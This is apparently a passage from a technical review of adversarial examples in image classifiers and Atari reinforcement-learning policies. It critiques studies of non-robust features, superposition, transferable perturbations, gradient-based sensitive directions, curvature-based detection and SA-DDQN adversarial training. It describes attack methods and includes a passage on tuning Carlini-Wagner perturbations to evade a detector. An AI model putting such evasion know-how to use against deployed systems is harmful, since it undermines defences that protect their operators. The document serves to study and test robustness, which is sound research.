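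Li and colleagues measured usefulness by training a linear classifier on each network's internal features and dividing its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the network had learned from ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.141 under diffusion, while the robust images scored 0.880 and 0.861. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four objectives was 0.307 for non-robust images and 0.791 for robust ones. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one objective.

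This weakens the claim that such features belong to the data alone. It doesn't refute Ilyas's group, because a pattern that helps with only one objective is still useful to a network trained on that objective. Li's group also found that perturbations transferred well between networks of three designs trained on labels, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks of the same design, so the objective mattered more than the architecture in that experiment.

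The same issue affects Korkmaz's conclusion that the shared directions are part of the games. All of her policies, including those trained to resist perturbations, learned by some form of Q-learning. They therefore share an objective as well as an architecture and preprocessing, and her experiments do not rule out the objective as the source of the transfer.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised and reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10. The reinforcement learning version treats classification as a one-step task in which the network picks a class and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct. Both versions used the same six-layer network. On clean images, the supervised classifier was 90.74% accurate and the reinforcement-trained one 88.50%. The next table gives their accuracy on images perturbed with PGD.

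| Classifier under attack | Perturbations from the supervised classifier | Perturbations from the reinforcement-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.81% | 48.45% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8.29% | 48.84% |

Perturbations computed on the reinforcement-trained classifier transferred much less well, but they were just as weak against that classifier itself, leaving its accuracy at 48.84%. The poor transfer therefore reflects mostly a failure to find strong perturbations, and is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces different features. Zou's group found that the gradient on this classifier kept changing direction during PGD, with a cosine of about −0.2 between successive steps, compared with about 0.8 for the supervised classifier. A stronger adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 16.71% for the reinforcement-trained classifier and 15.42% for the supervised one.

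In the left-hand column of the table, by contrast, perturbations from the supervised classifier harmed both classifiers almost equally, so the two seem to share weaknesses despite their different objectives. However, the perturbations' $L_2$ limit of 7 allows a typical change of about 32 grey levels per colour value (calculated for this reference), and when perturbations are this large, a weak alignment may be enough to harm both classifiers. The two objectives are also more alike than those Li's group compared, because both reward the correct label. An Atari policy has no correct label to learn from, and its actions affect which screens it receives next.

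### Many features in few dimensions

Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has units. This is possible if each feature corresponds to a direction and only a few features are active at once. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can change many features at once so that their side effects add up.

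Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. If the network stores all 100 equally well, as unit vectors spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, two of the vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.2. Changing one feature by 0.1 then shifts another by only about 0.02. But a perturbation of total length 0.1, divided among all the features in the right proportions, can shift a chosen feature by about 0.22, which is $\sqrt{100/20}$ times the perturbation's length. More than half of that shift comes from features unrelated to the chosen one. (These figures were calculated for this reference and ignore the network's final correction for small errors.)

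In the toy networks, making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis then used sparse autoencoders to examine ResNet18, an image classifier. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

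Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active in the classifier's last stage. The average was 126 for clean images, 351 for images perturbed with PGD, and 128 for images perturbed with FGSM. The PGD result fits their account, but the FGSM result fits it less well. The comparison also has no random perturbations of the same size, so some of the increase may just reflect unfamiliar input. They acknowledge that they can't adjust superposition directly in a real classifier, so they can't say how much of the classifier's vulnerability comes from superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies the same link in toy models and on public datasets.

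Superposition could also explain the relabelling result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation activates a mixture of features, and that a new network can learn from it because each feature is useful on its own. The perturbation as a whole then need not match any pattern in the data that predicts the target class. In a policy, a direction might therefore favour "left" through the side effects of many unrelated features, even if no faint pattern in the game indicates that left is the right move.

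Such a direction would transfer between two policies only if their networks stored features in similar arrangements, so that the side effects added up in the same way. Networks trained on the same images might do this. There is less reason to expect it of networks trained on different games, unless their shared design or the general look of Atari screens leads them to similar arrangements.

### Where the changed actions go in Atari

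Korkmaz's argument that policies use non-robust features relies on counting actions. For each action $a$, she records three frequencies:

- The **base** frequency is the share of states in an unperturbed episode in which the policy takes $a$.
- The **control** frequency comes from a perturbed episode. It is the share of states in which the policy would have taken $a$ if that state had been clean.
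- The **shifted** frequency is the share of states in the perturbed episode in which the policy actually takes $a$.

If the base and control frequencies differ, the perturbation has led the policy into different states. If the control and shifted frequencies differ, the perturbation has changed the policy's choices in the states it reached. For example, suppose a perturbed episode has 1,000 states. Without the perturbation, the policy would have moved up in 500 of them, but it does so in only 200. The control frequency for "up" is then 0.5 and the shifted frequency is 0.2.

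She also records which actions the policy took instead. Let $\tau$ be the share of states in which the perturbation changed the action, and $\rho$ the share in which it changed the action to one particular type. Then $\rho/\tau$ is the fraction of changed actions that became that type. In RoadRunner she counts "left" and "left with fire" as one type.

If a policy switched evenly among the other actions, each would receive $1/(n-1)$ of the changes, where $n$ is the number of actions in the game. Korkmaz lists the actions only for RoadRunner, which has 18 because each of nine joystick positions can be combined with the fire button pressed or released. For other games, the number of the action she singles out gives a minimum for $n$. Numbering starts at 0, so BankHeist has at least 17 actions and JamesBond at least 13. The last two columns use these limits and were calculated for this reference.

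| Game | Action singled out | Share of changed actions | Share under an even spread | Observed share divided by even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 0.708 | at least 0.059 | at most 12 |
| BankHeist | 16 | 0.380 | 0.059 to 0.063 | 6.1 to 6.5 |
| JamesBond | 12 | 0.345 | 0.059 to 0.083 | 4.1 to 5.9 |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12 | 0.279 | 0.118 | 2.4 |
| TimePilot | 1 | 0.185 | at least 0.059 | at most 3.1 |

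The CrazyClimber share is higher than an even spread across actions would give if the game has at least three actions, but the TimePilot share is higher only if its game has at least seven.

Exceeding an even spread is weak evidence, however, because the action in the table was presumably chosen for its high count. If changes were divided among 17 alternatives at random, with every possible division equally likely, the largest share would average about 0.20 (calculated for this reference). The shares in BankHeist and JamesBond are less than twice that, and the TimePilot share is slightly below it. With fewer alternatives, the largest share would tend to be higher. The TimePilot share is therefore almost no evidence of a push towards one action.

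A better comparison would use random noise strong enough to change as many actions as the computed direction does. Noise tends to make a policy switch to its second choice, which may be the same action in many states. If noise also sent a third of JamesBond's changed actions to action 12, the share of 0.345 would not be specific to the computed direction. Korkmaz does not report the share under noise. She also does not report $\tau$, so the shares do not show how many actions changed in total.

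CrazyClimber has the highest share, but it may be the weakest evidence of a consistent effect across different states. The player gets stuck in one place under the constant perturbation, and each moment spent there counts as another state. In a hypothetical episode, the player is stuck for 600 states in which the action changes to action 1, and the perturbation changes 250 actions elsewhere, none of them to action 1. The share would be 600/850, or 0.71, although the direction favoured action 1 in only one situation. The large gap between the game's base and control frequencies fits this explanation.

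The JamesBond result is more convincing, even though its share is lower. The base and control frequencies were similar, which suggests that the policy still encountered a fairly normal range of situations. Korkmaz also found that many different original actions changed to action 12. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, by contrast, the most common change was from one particular action to another.

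### Why a fixed direction did more harm in JamesBond

Reusing a single elastic-net direction throughout a JamesBond episode did far more harm than using a new perturbation in every state. This seems backwards, because each new perturbation was computed for the state in which it was applied.

The search looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, so it usually switches the policy to an action that the network rated almost as highly. That action may be nearly as good, and the new perturbation in the next state may lead to a different one. The player has to jump over obstacles to survive, and an occasional odd move does not necessarily spoil a jump. Korkmaz reports that the fixed direction, by contrast, kept pushing the policy towards action 12, which prevents the player from jumping far enough.

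The impact score therefore depends partly on how much repeating an action lowers the score in that game. A direction that favours a harmless action could change just as many choices but lower the score only slightly. To separate the effect of repetition from that of timing, researchers could leave the screen clean and replace the policy's choice with action 12 in randomly chosen states, as often as the perturbation did. If the score fell by the same amount, repetition alone would account for the harm, whereas a smaller drop would mean that the direction also changes actions at especially damaging moments.

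### What a consistent shift leaves open

Korkmaz argues that if a direction moves many states towards one action, it probably corresponds to a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose that action. She adds that a policy could use a non-robust feature without showing a consistent shift towards one action, because the same feature might call for "left" in one situation and "jump" in another. That is a fair point, but it means that scattered shifts don't count against her hypothesis, even though consistent ones count in its favour.

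A consistent shift shows that the network's response to the direction favours one action across many states. In that limited sense, the policy "uses" the pattern. But a non-robust feature must also be useful, and the action counts do not show whether the pattern predicts reward in the clean game.

A linear policy can shift consistently towards one action in response to a pattern that predicts nothing in the clean game. Suppose some pixels are black in every state of a game. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights on these pixels keep their random starting values. Suppose that on 100 of these pixels, the starting weight for action $b$ happens to be 0.05 higher than the weight for every other action. Brightening each of the 100 pixels by 0.02 then raises $b$'s score relative to the others by 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.10 in every state, which is enough to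 close the widest lead in the earlier linear example. The brightened pattern never appears in the clean game, so it cannot predict anything there.

A convolutional network reuses its filters across the screen, so this exact case is less likely in an Atari policy. Still, any part of the network that training barely changes could have a similar bias towards an action. Nakkiran's black and white images show that training can also create sensitivities that match no pattern in the data.

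Researchers could test usefulness directly. For a direction $v$ that favours action $b$, they could compute $\langle v, s\rangle$ in clean states to measure how strongly the pattern is present. They could then restart the game several times from each state, sometimes taking $b$ first and sometimes the policy's other leading choice, and compare the rewards that follow. If $b$ tends to earn more when $\langle v, s\rangle$ is high, the pattern is useful in roughly the sense that Ilyas's group defined. A null result would be less informative, because a deep network can respond to combinations of pixels that a single weighted sum misses.

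### A relabelling experiment for policies

The experiment of Ilyas's group has a natural counterpart for games, which Korkmaz's paper does not include. In Pong, it could work as follows:

1. Train a policy A in the usual way and record clean states from many episodes, along with the move A makes in each.
2. Assign each move a fixed replacement, such as down for up, stay for down, and up for stay.
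3. Perturb each state slightly so that A chooses the replacement, and label the state with that move.
4. Train a new network B, with different starting weights, to predict these labels.
5. Let B play the clean game.

In the training data, the visible position of the ball is now paired with the wrong move. If B learned only from the ball, it would move down when it should move up. So if B tended to make the right moves on clean screens, it must have learned from faint patterns that also appear in ordinary play.

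The score alone would be too strict a test. A classifier that labels 43.7% of photographs correctly is well above chance, but a Pong policy that makes the right move that often may still lose every point. Researchers should therefore also measure how often B agrees with A on clean states from new episodes, counting moves with the same effect as one and giving more weight to states where the choice of move matters.

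Two further sets of perturbations would make the result easier to interpret. The first would be built with Nakkiran's method against several independently trained Pong policies, and B should learn nothing useful from it. The second would be computed on an untrained network of the same design, to test the role of architecture. If the second set also harms trained policies but B learns nothing about the game from it, then perturbations can transfer between policies that share no useful feature.

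A positive result would show that the perturbations contain something that helps a network play, but this could be either a single faint pattern or the mixture of useful features that Gorton and Lewis describe. A negative result would also leave some doubt, because B learns by imitation while A learned from reward, and Li's group found that features useful for one objective can be nearly useless for another.

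Even a clear success in Pong would not show that different games share features. That would require network B to learn to play one game from perturbations produced using a policy trained on another. The two games would need the same set of actions, with similar meanings, for the labels to make sense in both.

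## Measuring sensitive directions from gradients

Gradients come closer to showing where a policy's sensitive directions point than impact scores and action counts, which record only the effects of a perturbation. At any state, the gradient of a policy's loss is the direction in which a very small step raises the loss fastest. Korkmaz's 2024 paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collects gradients from many states and condenses them into one vector, the principal non-Lipschitz direction. The name refers loosely to directions of rapid change, since the output of a Lipschitz function never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated her measurements.

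### One direction from many gradients

The method first turns a policy's Q-values into probabilities, giving each action a share proportional to $e^Q$. Let $a^*$ be the action the policy prefers in state $s$. The loss at a nearby observation $s'$ is

$$J(s,s') = -\log \pi(a^*\mid s'),$$

the same kind of loss that FGSM raises. In each visited state $s_i$, the method computes the gradient $g_i$ of this loss with respect to $s'$, evaluated at $s' = s_i$. It then forms the outer product $g_i g_i^\top$, a square table whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the product of the gradient's $j$-th and $k$-th values. Averaging these tables over a set $S$ of $n$ states gives

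$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top.$$

For an input of 28,224 values, this matrix has nearly 800 million entries. The principal non-Lipschitz direction $\mathcal{G}_S$ is the matrix's leading eigenvector, the unit vector it stretches most without turning.

To see why this vector summarises the gradients best, take any unit vector $z$ and multiply it into the matrix from both sides:

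$$z^\top \mathcal{L}(S)\, z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle z, g_i\rangle^2.$$

The right-hand side is the average squared length of the gradients' projections onto $z$, and the leading eigenvector maximizes the left-hand side. By the Pythagorean theorem, each gradient's squared length is the squared length of its projection plus that of the component perpendicular to $z$. The gradients' lengths are fixed, so the leading eigenvector also minimizes the average squared length of the perpendicular components.

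However, squaring discards the signs of the gradients. Suppose the gradient is $u$ in half the states and $-u$ in the other half. The average gradient is then zero, but $u$ is still the leading eigenvector. Adding $u$ to every screen would raise the loss in half the states and make the policy more confident in its choice in the rest. A fixed mask along a strong principal direction therefore may not work.

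*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) has the same limitation. It derives the leading eigenvector as an attack on neural networks that decode noisy signals. If the curvature of the loss is at most $\beta$, a step of size $\alpha$ along $z$ raises the loss on input $i$ by at least $\alpha\langle z,g_i\rangle - \beta\alpha^2/2$. With the best $\alpha$ for each input, this bound is $\langle z,g_i\rangle^2/(2\beta)$, so the leading eigenvector maximises the average guaranteed increase. But the best $\alpha$ varies in size and sign between inputs, while a fixed mask applies the same step to all of them.

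Squaring also gives long gradients extra weight. For Korkmaz's loss, the gradient works out as

$$g = \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(\nabla Q_a - \nabla Q_{a^*}\big),$$

so it is longer where the policy gives other actions more probability. Consider two states with two actions each and the same difference in slope between the Q-values. If the preferred action leads by 0.1 in one state and by 3 in the other, the narrow lead produces a gradient 10 times as long, which counts 100 times as much in the matrix (calculated for this reference). States in which the policy is almost indifferent can thus dominate the result, although changing the action there may cost little reward.

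*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) avoids this for image classifiers by scaling every gradient to length 1 first, and explains theoretically why the leading eigenvector works as a universal perturbation. The idea goes back at least to *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), which built universal perturbations from a related decomposition of a network's internal responses, using relatively few images. Korkmaz did not test this on Atari by adding $\mathcal{G}_S$ to the screen and recording the score. Perturbing the screen along her principal direction may well reduce reward sharply, but the experiments don't establish this.

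### The feature correlation quotient

To compare two sets of states, Korkmaz asks how well the leading direction of one set summarises the gradients of the other. The feature correlation quotient is

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{\sum_{s_i\in S}\langle \mathcal{G}_{S'},\, g_i\rangle^2}{\sum_{s_i\in S}\langle \mathcal{G}_{S},\, g_i\rangle^2}.$$

The numerator is how much of the gradients in $S$ the direction from $S'$ captures, and the denominator is the most that any single direction can capture. The quotient therefore lies between 0 and 1.

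For example, if $\mathcal{L}(S)$ is the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 1, its leading direction is (1, 0), which captures 4. If the leading direction of $S'$ lies 60 degrees away, at (0.5, 0.87), it captures 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.75. The quotient is 1.75/4, or about 0.44.

The quotient is higher than the squared cosine of 60 degrees, which is only 0.25, because the second direction also picks up some of the gradients' smaller component. The quotient is never below the squared cosine between the two leading directions, so its square root is an upper limit on their cosine. A low quotient therefore proves that the two directions differ. The quotient sets no lower limit on the cosine, so a high value may only mean that several directions are about equally good. With diag(4, 3.9), for example, a direction at a right angle to the first would still score 0.975.

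Korkmaz reports the quotient but not the share of the gradients that the leading direction captures. In the example, this share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A quotient near 1 would be much less interesting if the direction captured only 2% of the gradients in either set. Her claim of an "approximately linear structure" therefore depends partly on this share.

### Stability within a game

The policies in this study use DDQN with a dueling architecture, and each set of states comes from ten episodes. Korkmaz compares one unperturbed set with another to show how much the leading direction varies by chance, then compares the first set with sets from episodes in which the policy saw altered screens.

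Four of the alterations are adversarial, and the other five are ordinary image changes. For the adversarial ones, she used Carlini-Wagner, elastic-net, Nesterov momentum and DeepFool. Nesterov momentum takes repeated gradient steps and carries part of each step over to the next. DeepFool repeatedly moves the input to the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation of the network.

| Compared with an unperturbed set | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
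|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second unperturbed set | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Elastic-net | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
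| Perspective change | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blurring | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The margins of error are below 0.08 except for compression in Freeway, where it is 0.24. The unperturbed quotients imply that the leading directions of two ordinary sets of episodes are at least 5 degrees apart in Freeway, 24 in BankHeist, 29 in RoadRunner and 45 in Pong (calculated for this reference).

These quotients are far higher than a random direction's would be. If the leading direction captured a tenth of the gradients' total squared length, a random direction would have an average quotient of about 0.0004 (also calculated for this reference). But random directions are a weak baseline, for the same reason that Gaussian noise is a weak control in the transfer experiments. The leading direction of an untrained network with the same architecture would be a stronger baseline.

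Almost every alteration lowers the quotient. Korkmaz attributes the additional decrease to changes in the policy's non-robust features, but altering the screen also changes how the policy plays, and therefore which states enter the set. The second unperturbed set controls for the game's randomness but not for bad play. In her 2022 experiments, Korkmaz found that perturbing Pong and BankHeist greatly changed which actions the policies would have chosen on clean screens, which suggests that they had reached different situations. Perturbing the recorded states of a normal episode one by one, without letting the policy act on them, would separate the two effects.

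Rotation and perspective changes also make the quotient harder to interpret because they move objects to different pixels. If a policy is sensitive to the area around its paddle and a rotation shifts that area, the leading direction changes too. The quotient compares directions pixel by pixel, so it would fall even if the policy still responded to the same feature. This might partly explain Freeway's drop to 0.14 under rotation. The low values under blurring and the adversarial perturbations are harder to explain this way because those changes leave objects in place.

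In Pong, compression gives the same quotient as no alteration, to four decimal places. Korkmaz's images of the leading direction in the two cases both emphasise the strip where the paddle moves. She notes that the positive and negative areas have swapped, but this has no significance, because the negative of a leading eigenvector is also a leading eigenvector.

### High transfer but low stability in Pong

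In Korkmaz's 2022 experiments, perturbations transferred most completely in Pong, where every computed direction did close to the maximum damage. Yet Pong also has the least stable leading direction of the four games. The leading direction from one set of episodes captures only half as much of a second set's gradients as the second set's own leading direction does.

The pattern extends to the other two games that appear in both studies. Pong has the highest impacts, followed by RoadRunner and then BankHeist, with both search methods and whether the direction comes from the same game or another one. The unperturbed quotients are in the opposite order. With only three games, a reversal like this would happen by chance one time in six, and the four sets of impacts are not independent (this comparison was made for this reference).

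If one stable feature caused the transfer in Pong, the gradients from separate episodes should align with nearly the same direction. The low quotient is more consistent with a fragile policy that fails along many directions, in which case a transferred perturbation only has to resemble one of them to work.

Some independent evidence for the same conclusion comes from a test of whether someone could use FLARE to falsely claim another person's policy. Tekgul and Asokan computed masks from the average gradient of one policy, without the usual term that discourages transfer, and measured how often other policies took the same action as the source policy under the mask. For DQN policies in Pong, agreement with independently trained networks averaged between 0.01 and 0.07, even when the mask could change each input value by up to 0.5. The policy that behaved most like the source agreed in 33% to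 40% of states.

Pong has six actions, so policies that chose evenly and independently among them would agree about 17% of the time. A mask that activated a shared "move up" feature should have produced much higher agreement. Because several Pong actions cause the same movement, the policies may have agreed on movements more often than on actions. Agreement was much higher among PPO policies, at 0.52 to 0.59, so the DQN result doesn't hold for every training algorithm.

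The quotient can also be low even when a feature is stable. For example, 99 of the gradients in a set of 100 states might equal the same unit vector $u$, while the other is perpendicular to $u$ and 20 times as long. The long gradient has a squared length of 400, and the squared lengths of the others sum to 99, so the long gradient alone determines the leading direction. A second set without it would have $u$ as its leading direction, and the quotient would be 99/400, or about 0.25, although nearly all the gradients in the two sets are identical. The critical moments just before a point in Pong could conceivably have this effect. Scaling the gradients to equal length would show whether they do.

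Transfer also doesn't need a dominant direction, since a cosine of less than 0.1 can be enough at the step lengths in these experiments. The two studies trained different networks, and Freeway, which has a very stable direction, was as vulnerable as Pong to Tekgul and Marchal's fixed masks. The disagreement between the studies therefore makes fragility a more likely explanation of Pong's high impacts but does not prove it. Even so, Pong's near-total transfer shouldn't count as the best evidence for a shared feature.

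### Curvature around ordinary and perturbed states

A gradient describes the loss only for very small steps. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) examines how the loss curves over slightly longer steps to recognise perturbed screens during play.

In a simpler test, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen add a little random noise to an observation and record the change in loss. If the loss were linear over that distance, the noise would raise it as often as it lowered it, and the average change would be zero for both ordinary and perturbed states. Instead, the average clearly differed between the two. They conclude that the linear approximation fails in practice. This failure also limits how well a principal direction computed from gradients can describe the effect of a full-sized perturbation.

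Their main test measures the error of the linear approximation directly. It takes a small step $\eta$ along the sign of the gradient and computes

$$D(s) = J(s+\eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla J(s)\cdot\eta\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H\,\eta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. At ordinary states $D$ is mostly negative, so the loss ends up lower than the gradient predicts. At perturbed states $D$ is higher. The test records the mean and spread of $D$ during unperturbed play and flags any state that lies too far from the mean.

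The explanation rests on the assumption that a perturbed observation is a local optimum of the attacker's search. Suppose the attacker minimises the loss for a chosen wrong action plus a penalty for distance from the original screen. At a local minimum, this sum can't have negative curvature in any direction. If the penalty's curvature is at most $c$, the loss can't have curvature below $-c$, because the attacker could then reduce the sum by moving along that direction. This bound doesn't apply to ordinary states, since training adjusts the network's weights rather than the screen.

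Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold for real attacks, which optimise other objectives and don't always reach a local minimum. The test still worked well. The table gives the share of perturbed states that each test detected in seven games at a 1% false positive rate.

| Perturbation | Curvature test, lowest to highest | Noise test, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
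| FGSM | 99.4% to 100% | 41% to 99% |
| FGSM with momentum | 91% to 100% | 47% to 99% |
| Nesterov momentum | 87% to 100% | 57% to 99.7% |
| DeepFool | 86% to 99.6% | 27% to 94% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71% to 99% | 12% to 79% |
| Elastic-net | 69% to 94% | 21% to 74% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% per state would produce about 12 false alarms in an unperturbed episode of 1,250 states, roughly the length of Kos and Song's Pong episodes.

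The researchers also designed Carlini-Wagner perturbations to evade detection by adding $D$ to the quantity the search minimises. They looked for the least detectable version that kept at least 90% of the attack's impact. The detection rate fell to between 38% and 85%, depending on the game. Making the perturbation harder to detect also made it less likely to change the action, which supports the idea that the two goals conflict. No independent test of the method appears to have been published.

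The difference in $D$ may reflect gradient length as well as curvature. The test divides the step by the gradient's length, so the step is longer where the gradient is shorter. With the same curvature, a gradient twice as long makes $D$ four times smaller in magnitude (calculated for this reference). If perturbed states, which often lie near a decision boundary, tend to have longer gradients, this could explain part of the difference. Reporting the curvature for steps of equal length would show whether it does.

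Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen computed every perturbation for the state in which they used it. They did not test perturbations taken from another state or game, which is the important case for shared directions. The theoretical argument does not apply to such a perturbation, because no search in the current state produced it. Even in its original state, a perturbation stops being a local optimum once an experimenter rescales it to a fixed length, as in the 2022 transfer experiments.

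The detector may still catch borrowed perturbations, because it detected FGSM almost every time, and FGSM also performs no search and takes only a single step. Unlike a borrowed vector, though, FGSM follows the gradient at the state it perturbs. If the test missed borrowed vectors that cause large losses, an attacker could evade it with little computation by using a fixed mask.

### No angle between two policies

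Every quotient in the table above compares sets of states from one policy playing one game, so the quotients do not measure whether policies trained separately, or on different games, have similar sensitive directions. The same formula could measure this because all Atari inputs have the same size. For example, researchers could take the leading direction from a BankHeist policy and compute how much of a Pong policy's gradients it captures. No published study appears to report such a quotient, or any direct measurement of the angle between the sensitive directions of two reinforcement learning policies.

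*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured these angles for classifiers by computing the cosine between the input gradients of pairs of models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The higher the cosine, the more similar the perturbations optimised against each model were. The calculation is fast because it doesn't require running an attack. According to the paper, the cosine is only a relative measure of transfer, since success also depends on the length of the target's gradients. In Pong, a borrowed direction can do great harm either because it is well aligned with the target's gradient or because that gradient is long, and impact scores don't distinguish the two.

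The input gradients of different classifiers are often poorly aligned, as with the five photograph networks described earlier. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that they can become even less aligned as an attack takes more steps.

A cosine may also be low because noise specific to each network obscures a common component. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations to remove such noise, then compared the results of different attack algorithms on the same image. The average cosines were between 0.43 and 0.64 within the outlines of the pictured objects. Different attacks on a classifier can therefore produce similar patterns, whereas Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net directions transferred very differently between Atari games. Averaging over several training runs before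 comparing two games would make a weak common direction easier to detect.

The closest comparison for reinforcement learning concerns where policies are vulnerable, not in which direction. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared five policies for a task called Jumping World that differed only in their random starting weights. It divided the input space into regions and used a verification algorithm to estimate the share of vulnerable inputs in each. The resulting maps varied greatly between policies, even though all five succeeded more than 95% of the time. Separate training runs can thus leave policies vulnerable in quite different places, so it is risky to assume that their sensitive directions coincide without measuring them.

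## What adversarial training does to the sensitive directions

A policy has to act differently on different screens, so its input space always contains decision boundaries and directions that cross them. Adversarial training can move these boundaries further from ordinary screens and change their orientation, but it can't remove them. If adversarially trained policies still fail along the same directions as ordinary policies, the shared weakness isn't specific to standard training.

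Korkmaz compared SA-DDQN with DDQN on Atari in papers from 2021, 2022 and 2024, and two of her conclusions seem to contradict each other. In 2022 she wrote that the two kinds of policy "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions". In 2024, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* described their unstable directions as "disjoint".

### The SA-DDQN penalty

SA-DDQN comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They consider an adversary who changes what the agent sees but leaves the game itself untouched. In state $s$, the adversary may show the agent any observation from a set $B(s)$. For Atari, this set holds every screen that differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each brightness value. SA-DDQN adds the following penalty to the usual training loss:

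$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\ -m\Big\}.$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the action the policy prefers on the clean screen. The square bracket contains a rival action's Q-value minus that of $a^*(s)$, both on the perturbed screen, so a positive value means the perturbation has changed the policy's choice. The two inner maxima select the strongest rival on the worst permitted screen. The small positive constant $m$ sets a floor, so once $a^*(s)$ leads by more than $m$ even on the worst screen, a wider lead no longer lowers the penalty. The sum runs over the states in a training batch.

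Suppose a policy assigns "up" a value of 2.0 and "down" a value of 1.7 on a clean screen, and the worst permitted perturbation changes these to 1.80 and 1.95. The state then adds 0.15 to the penalty, the amount by which "down" exceeds "up". If further training changes the worst-case values to 1.90 for "up" and 1.60 for "down", and $m$ is 0.1, the state contributes −0.1, as it would for any lead of at least 0.1.

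Because the formula does not include reward, training protects a choice between two equally good actions as strongly as a choice that determines the outcome of the game.

The linear policy from Proposition 3.2 shows which directions the penalty discourages. (The argument and its figures were worked out for this reference.) An adversary who may change each input by $\epsilon$ will move every one of them in whichever direction favours the rival action $b$. The bracket then becomes

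$$-\langle w_{a^*}-w_b,\ s\rangle+\epsilon\,\|w_{a^*}-w_b\|_1.$$

The first term is the negative of the clean lead. The second is the most the adversary can reduce that lead, and it grows with the $L_1$ norm of the difference between the weight vectors. For a fixed Euclidean norm, the $L_1$ norm is smaller when fewer inputs have large weight differences, so the penalty favours concentrating the difference on few inputs.

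In the earlier linear example, the difference between two weight vectors had a Euclidean length of 1.26, and the leads ranged from 0.05 to 0.10. If that difference is spread evenly over all 28,224 inputs, changing each input by one grey level (1/255) can reduce a lead by 0.83, far more than enough to change the action. If the difference is confined to 100 inputs, the same changes can reduce a lead by slightly less than 0.05, so no action changes.

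The concentrated policy is still vulnerable to larger changes in those 100 inputs. A step of Euclidean length 0.25 along the weight difference changes each of them by 0.025, or about six grey levels. This shifts the scores by 0.32, as it did before, and closes even the widest lead. In this simple model, adversarial training should leave the sensitive directions in place but concentrate them on fewer pixels.

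### What the certificate covers

Training requires an estimate of the worst screen in $B(s)$, and Zhang and Chen's group tried two ways to get it. PGD searches for a damaging perturbation but may miss the worst one, so it can underestimate the danger. Convex relaxation calculates bounds guaranteed to contain every Q-value the permitted screens could produce, but these bounds usually overestimate the danger. If the preferred action still has the highest Q-value under these pessimistic bounds, it is certified, meaning that no permitted perturbation can change it.

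The Atari experiments used $\epsilon$ = 1/255. For policies trained with convex relaxation, Zhang and Chen's group could certify every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. They could certify none of the actions of policies trained with PGD. The bounds may be too loose to certify an action that is in fact robust, so this result doesn't mean that the PGD-trained policies are easy to attack.

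A certificate holds for one policy, one state and one size of perturbation. The longest perturbation it can cover shifts all 28,224 values by one grey level and has a Euclidean length of 0.66. A perturbation spread evenly over 100 values reaches the same one-level limit at a length of 0.04 (both lengths calculated for this reference). The elastic-net search tends to produce concentrated perturbations, so its vectors leave the certified region at much shorter lengths than diffuse ones do.

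### Borrowed directions against adversarially trained policies

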